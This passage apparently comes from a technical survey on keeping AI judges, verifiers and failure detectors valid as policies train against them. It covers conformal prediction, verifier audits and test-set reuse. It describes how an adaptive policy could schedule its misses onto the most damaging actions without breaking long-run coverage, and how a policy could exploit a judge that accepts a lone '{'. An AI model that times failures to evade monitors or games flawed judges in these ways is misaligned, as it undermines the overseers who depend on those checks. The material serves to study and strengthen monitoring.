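If a policy may choose any inputs and nobody knows the density ratios, no informative set can guarantee coverage for the next output, because the truth may always lie outside it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes coverage over the long run as the best one can generally hope for. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, achieves this by adjusting the margin after every label. A simple version updates the margin $q_t$ by

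$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. A miss widens the next set, and a hit narrows it slightly.

The proof needs no assumption about the inputs. Suppose errors lie between 0 and $B$. Once the margin reaches $B$, the set can't miss, so the margin falls. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty and always misses, so the margin rises. It therefore stays within a range of width $B + \eta$. Each round changes the margin by $\eta(m_t - \alpha)$, so these changes can't add up to more than that width, and

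$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a more general form of this bound that lets the step size shrink. With $B = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of its target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.21 points after 10,000, even against an adaptive adversary.

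Such a strong result is possible because long-run coverage is a very weak requirement. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that meets it while ignoring the data. For a 10% miss rate, the algorithm includes every possible value in nine rounds out of every ten and gives the narrowest possible set in the tenth. If that narrowest set is empty, exactly 10% of rounds miss, and no set is useful. The paper proposes also requiring low regret to rule out such algorithms. However, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that regret measures for arbitrary sequences often have no direct connection to the usual coverage guarantees.

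A policy can exploit the weakness even when the algorithm uses the data. At $\alpha = 10\%$, a miss raises the margin by $0.9\eta$, and nine hits together lower it by the same amount. A policy could indefinitely repeat a cycle of nine ordinary outputs followed by one whose error exceeds the margin. The miss rate would then match the 10% target, but every miss could fall on the most damaging action.

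*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that a very tight long-run guarantee can also make coverage swing from round to round, even when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. An algorithm can avoid these swings if its long-run error is allowed to shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.1% after a million rounds.

The basic method also needs a true label in every round. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that must choose in each round between giving a prediction set and requesting the label. The learner tries to limit both misses and requests. The paper assumes an oblivious adversary, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a policy that reacts to the learner.

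### Density ratios and safe policies for language models

Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long reply, so a language model's density ratios can be extreme. At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model, a reply with the average log-ratio is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. By the earlier rule, the prediction set for that reply at a 10% miss rate is unlimited unless the developer has about 200,000 labeled reference replies.

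Conformal Policy Control avoids unlimited sets by restricting the policy. When losses are at most 1, its worst-case term limits the capped policy's largest density ratio to about $\alpha n/(1-\alpha)$, even if none of the $n$ labeled outputs is harmful. With 10,000 labels and a 5% limit, no reply can be more than about 526 times as likely as under the safe policy, so the KL divergence is at most 6.3 nats. Best-of-526 sampling can move the policy roughly as far, and rejection sampling from the safe policy can take 526 draws per reply. In the experiments on iterated RLHF, policies moved as far as 200 nats.

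Lower risk limits require even more labels. To certify even the safe policy at a limit of 0.01%, the method needs 9,999 labeled outputs with no harm among them, and with only that many it doesn't let the policy move away from the safe one. Letting some replies become 100 times more likely than under the safe policy takes about a million labels. The labels also have to record true harm, because if they come from a judge that misses some kind of harm, the limit applies only to the harm the judge recognizes.

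Finding a safe starting policy may be harder than collecting the labels. The model before optimization is a natural candidate, but its risk is known only for the prompts on which it was measured. Attackers can send prompts that are rare in that sample, and a cap on how the policy replies doesn't prevent users' prompts from changing.

### Failure detectors that a policy trains against

Robotics researchers use conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for detectors that monitor a robot policy's internal signals. A detector raises an alarm when its risk score passes a level that few successful runs reached. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains, calibrates and evaluates one such detector while keeping the policy frozen.

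*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, concludes that the guarantee from conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens once a policy trains against the detector. Recalibrating once doesn't solve this, because the next round of training shifts the policy's runs again. The survey's conclusion follows from the exchangeability requirement, and it doesn't include measurements of how fast the guarantee weakens.

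The standard test for whether the guarantee has lapsed ranks each new case against the earlier ones. Under exchangeability all ranks are equally likely, so a persistent excess of high or low ranks reveals a change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the ranks evenly spread, even when the test uses full knowledge of the original distribution. The test can therefore show that the policy's runs have changed, but finding no change doesn't establish that the old threshold is still valid.

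## Testing and refreshing a judge as the policy improves

Every guarantee for a judge depends on an error rate measured on labeled outputs. As a policy improves, its failures change, so an old measurement may no longer describe the judge's errors. Retraining on the policy's latest outputs can make the judge worse, and a test set that developers reuse can give misleading results even if the outputs never change.

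### Fewer failures, but harder to detect

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that learned to put a cube in a tray. The judge was a fixed vision-language model that classified each attempt as a success or failure from one final image, taken by a low front camera. The paper focuses on one type of failure, the "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor.

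In each round, they ran 100 attempts, kept the ones the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted the policy to them. They recorded the judge's verdicts but didn't use them in training. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 500 attempts each. The middle column shows a control in which they refitted the policy to every attempt, successful or not.

| | Untrained policy | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
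|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Attempts ending in a hover that the judge accepted | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training cut undetected hovers by more than 80%, but the judge missed half of the hovers that remained. The judge did not change, and its verdicts had no effect on training, so the policy was not exploiting it. The tray's rim is 2 cm high and, viewed from the front, can hide the gap under a cube held below that height. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

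This change in the mix explains nearly all of the rise. If the judge had kept accepting hovers above and below the rim at the same rates as before training, the new mix alone would have raised its acceptance rate from 31% to 48%, and the actual rate over all runs together was 49%. The mix probably changed because the controller used the same height setting whether it released the cube or held it. Training on successes lowered that height, but because the release probability was capped, the gripper still failed to open in about 2% of attempts at the tray.

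The absolute miss rate (undetected failures per attempt) equals the failure rate multiplied by the conditional miss rate (the share of failures the judge accepts). Developers need both miss rates because the absolute rate measures how much undetected failure the system produces now, while the conditional rate measures how much protection the judge gives when something goes wrong. An outdated conditional rate leads to wrong estimates. In 10,000 attempts by the trained policy, the judge caught 89 hovers. An operator who assumed that it still missed 31% would infer about 40 undetected hovers, but there were 86. The conditional rate alone would also be misleading, because its rise suggests that the system had become more dangerous.

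A fixed test set had not revealed the problem. The judge accepted no failures in the researchers' original diagnostic images for this task and camera, because every hover in them was above the rim. A different camera could have helped, since the judge accepted all 160 below-rim hovers in images taken from an oblique angle but none in images taken from above.

In other experiments, the judge did select the training data, and it mattered which attempts it misjudged as well as how many. With a smaller judge, 15.4% of the final policy's attempts left the cube behind the tray. The figure was 1.2% when each round had the same numbers of correct and mistaken acceptances, but the accepted successes and failures were chosen at random. The effect was clear in four of eight settings. Making the judge stricter sometimes lowered the policy's final success rate. In one setting, a higher threshold cut it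 from 91.4% to 72.8%, probably because the judge then rejected about two thirds of true successes.

The main result comes from a single judge, task and camera, and a scripted controller with only a few parameters. Only 175 hovers remained after training, between 4 and 15 per run. The 95% interval for the rise in the conditional miss rate is 9.7 to 28.1 percentage points. About half of the rise also appeared in the control, so part of the rise came from the fitting method rather than from learning to succeed. Guan and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing the effect in earlier runs, and they note that a neural policy might not link the two heights this way.

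### When an audit stops measuring the verifier

A change in the mix of failures can also make a good verifier look bad. Suppose a math answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format, and one verifier checks only the format. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, ask what happens if developers test this verifier against overall success on the policy's latest outputs and retrain it when the result drops. They show that the parts of this loop are in common use, but they don't claim that any lab runs exactly this loop.

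The test result is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

Let $q$ be the share of failures that already meet the verifier's own condition. In the example, these are well-formatted wrong answers. A randomly chosen failure is one of these with probability $q$ and a badly formatted answer with probability $1-q$, so

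$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with badly formatted answers and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with well-formatted wrong ones. A perfect format verifier gives 1 to every well-formatted answer and 0 to every other answer. Its $A_{\text{own}}$ is therefore 1. But it gives successes and well-formatted wrong answers the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 1/2, and

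$$\text{AUC} = (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

As the policy learns the format, $q$ approaches 1 and the perfect verifier's AUC falls toward 0.5. In an experiment on GSM8K, training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, the share of full successes from 30% to 65%, and $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect format verifier's AUC would have fallen from 0.922 to 0.519. The learned verifier's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although its $A_{\text{own}}$ barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.995.

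At this point, the audit contains no information about how well the verifier checks the format. With $q = 0.96$, an AUC of 0.506 is consistent with both a perfect $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 (if $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.485) and the worst possible $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0 (if $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.527). In general, every value of $A_{\text{own}}$ is possible once $q$ is at least both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

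The audit can also rank a worse format verifier first. Suppose a second verifier has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of only 0.9, but its scores also partly track correctness, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.7. Its AUC is higher than the perfect format verifier's whenever $q$ exceeds 1/3. At $q = 0.96$, the second verifier gets 0.71 and the perfect one 0.52. The best predictor of overall success gets the highest AUC, so ranking by AUC suits developers who want to predict success but not those who rely on the verifier to enforce a particular constraint.

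Cieślak and Łubiński found such a reversal in GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labeled with emotions. A text "succeeded" if it expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A verifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on its own condition but only 0.442 in the audit. Mixing in the score of a gratitude verifier lowered the AUC on the annoyance condition to 0.570 and raised the audit AUC to 0.681. They trained no policy, and they chose this pair of emotions after the fact to illustrate the effect.

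### Refreshing a verifier on current outputs

Retraining in response to a misleading audit can do damage. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that design software for processing electrocardiograms (ECGs). The verifier checks whether a design is valid and stays within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. After training, designs that broke these limits were so rare that no usable group of candidates from the Llama runs contained any. In the runs with another model, Phi, 64% to 72% of groups contained none.

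The researchers retrained the verifier on the trained policies' outputs and tested it on outputs from before training. The table gives the verifier's AUC on its own condition for two types of verifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

| Data for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
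| New outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labeled by the verifier's own condition | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus outputs from before training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Verifiers retrained on labels for overall success learned the wrong task. When the researchers used them as a filter in best-of-16 selection, this retraining raised the violation rate among chosen designs by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Correct labels weren't always enough, because a verifier can't learn where the limits are from new outputs with almost no violations. Adding an equal number of older outputs prevented the damage in all four cases.

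Retraining each verifier whenever its audit AUC fell by 0.05 would have damaged all four, even though each was still perfect on the older outputs. Retraining on overall success raised the audit result in two cases and lowered it in two.

On the emotion data, the type of example mattered more than the number. With only eight annoyed texts in its training data, the annoyance verifier had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random texts raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606.

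These verifiers were small, and the ECG study used a single benchmark with limits that a program can check exactly. Nobody has yet repeated the retraining experiment with a verifier the size of a language model, or during online reinforcement learning.

The most direct way to fix the audit is to test the verifier on failures of its own condition, but these get harder to find as the policy improves. By the paper's bound, estimating $A_{\text{own}}$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,100 labeled failures when $q$ is 0.16 and about 44,000 when $q$ is 0.96. Stored failures from earlier policies are much easier to obtain, but they only test whether the verifier still recognizes old mistakes, not whether it recognizes the current policy's. In the robot study, the judge would have scored perfectly throughout training on a test set of hovers above the rim. Developers therefore also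 need failures from the current policy and cases constructed to lie close to the boundary between success and failure.

### Reusing one test set

Developers often compare many judges on the same labeled outputs. If they fix the set of judges in advance, this makes the accuracy estimates only slightly less reliable. With 10,000 test outputs, a single judge's measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with 95% probability. For that to hold for 1,000 judges at once, the margin grows to 2.3 points.

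The usual guarantee fails when developers choose later candidates based on earlier results, because the candidates then depend on the test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple attack in which an analyst submits sets of random verdicts on all the test outputs, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

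The table shows what this does to a test set of 10,000 outputs, half of them good. None of the judges has any skill, so each has a true accuracy of 50%.

| Random judges tested | Measured accuracy of the best one | Measured accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Picking the best of many judges slightly inflates the chosen judge's score. The majority vote's score rises far more because each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote would still be right only half the time on new outputs.

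An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random features. The simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

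### How many questions a sample can answer

If a test set returns exact averages, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of adaptive questions. Adding random noise to each answer slows this growth, because the analyst then learns less about any particular example. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) notes that with Gaussian noise, a sample size proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ is enough to answer $k$ questions. This guarantee comes from differential privacy, a property of algorithms whose output probabilities barely change when one example in the data changes.

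At a fixed accuracy, $n$ examples can support on the order of $n^2$ questions. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) states that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Slower methods can answer exponentially many questions, but the running time of the one in the 2014 paper grows exponentially with the number of features.

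The reusable holdout, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, reveals information about the holdout set only when necessary. The analyst can study the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the averages on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery.

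The theorem allows very many questions as long as few of them draw on the budget, but its constants are very large. For 1,000 questions, ten corrections and accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires about 69 million holdout examples. Collecting a fresh test set for every question would take only about 2 million examples. The researchers used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the theorem's values are not meant for direct use.

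The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, reveals even less. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The history of announcements therefore takes few bits to describe. The proof takes the ordinary bound for candidates fixed in advance and applies it to every possible history at once.

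With 10,000 labels and the best margin, this proof guarantees the leading score to within about 16 percentage points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. These guarantees are weak, but they barely worsen with more submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the error close to what chance alone would produce. It also closely reproduced the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions.

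The guarantee assumes that each competitor has a single history of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size in its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. The same would apply to a team that runs many research agents, each with its own record of scores, and then combines what they learn.

### What happens in practice

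Ordinary tuning usually does much less damage than a deliberate attack. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing the best of 30 configurations on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data, using 36,000 trained models. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. But on the three benchmarks reported in most detail, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 pairs of model and benchmark. The ranking of models barely changed. On two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same configuration in more than 40% of runs.

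One explanation is that developers mostly use a test set to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one, which Blum and Hardt point out amounts to running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Another is that the candidate models make similar predictions, so a long search may test fewer distinct models than it seems to.

Automated searches can overfit small test sets even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on 15 directories of code until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Part of the gap could be because the original 15 were easier. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that one automatic optimizer for AI agents improved results on the tasks it was tuned on, but its gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

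### How far the analogy with training a policy goes

Training a policy against a judge resembles adaptive data analysis, because both use past scores to decide what to try next and tend to favor options whose scores are too high. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that search for programs. The theory of adaptive data analysis applies directly when developers tune a judge's prompt against a fixed set of human labels, or choose checkpoints, penalty weights or the $n$ in best-of-n on one labeled test set.

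A test set misleads because of accidents of sampling, which average to zero for any candidate fixed in advance and shrink as the set grows. A judge's own mistakes don't shrink as the set grows. A judge that accepts a lone "{" as a correct math answer will do so on a million fresh problems. Noise can hide small accidental advantages from a search, but a large reward for "{" will still stand out.

Measuring how often the judge is wrong about the current policy's outputs takes new labels, because a reusable holdout contains only reference outputs. A fresh random sample of 738 labeled outputs from the current policy, used once, gives the judge's overall error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however training changed the policy. Estimating the conditional miss rate (the share of failures the judge misses) with the same precision takes 738 failures. If the policy fails 3%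 of the time, as the trained robot did, finding that many failures takes about 25,000 attempts with true labels.
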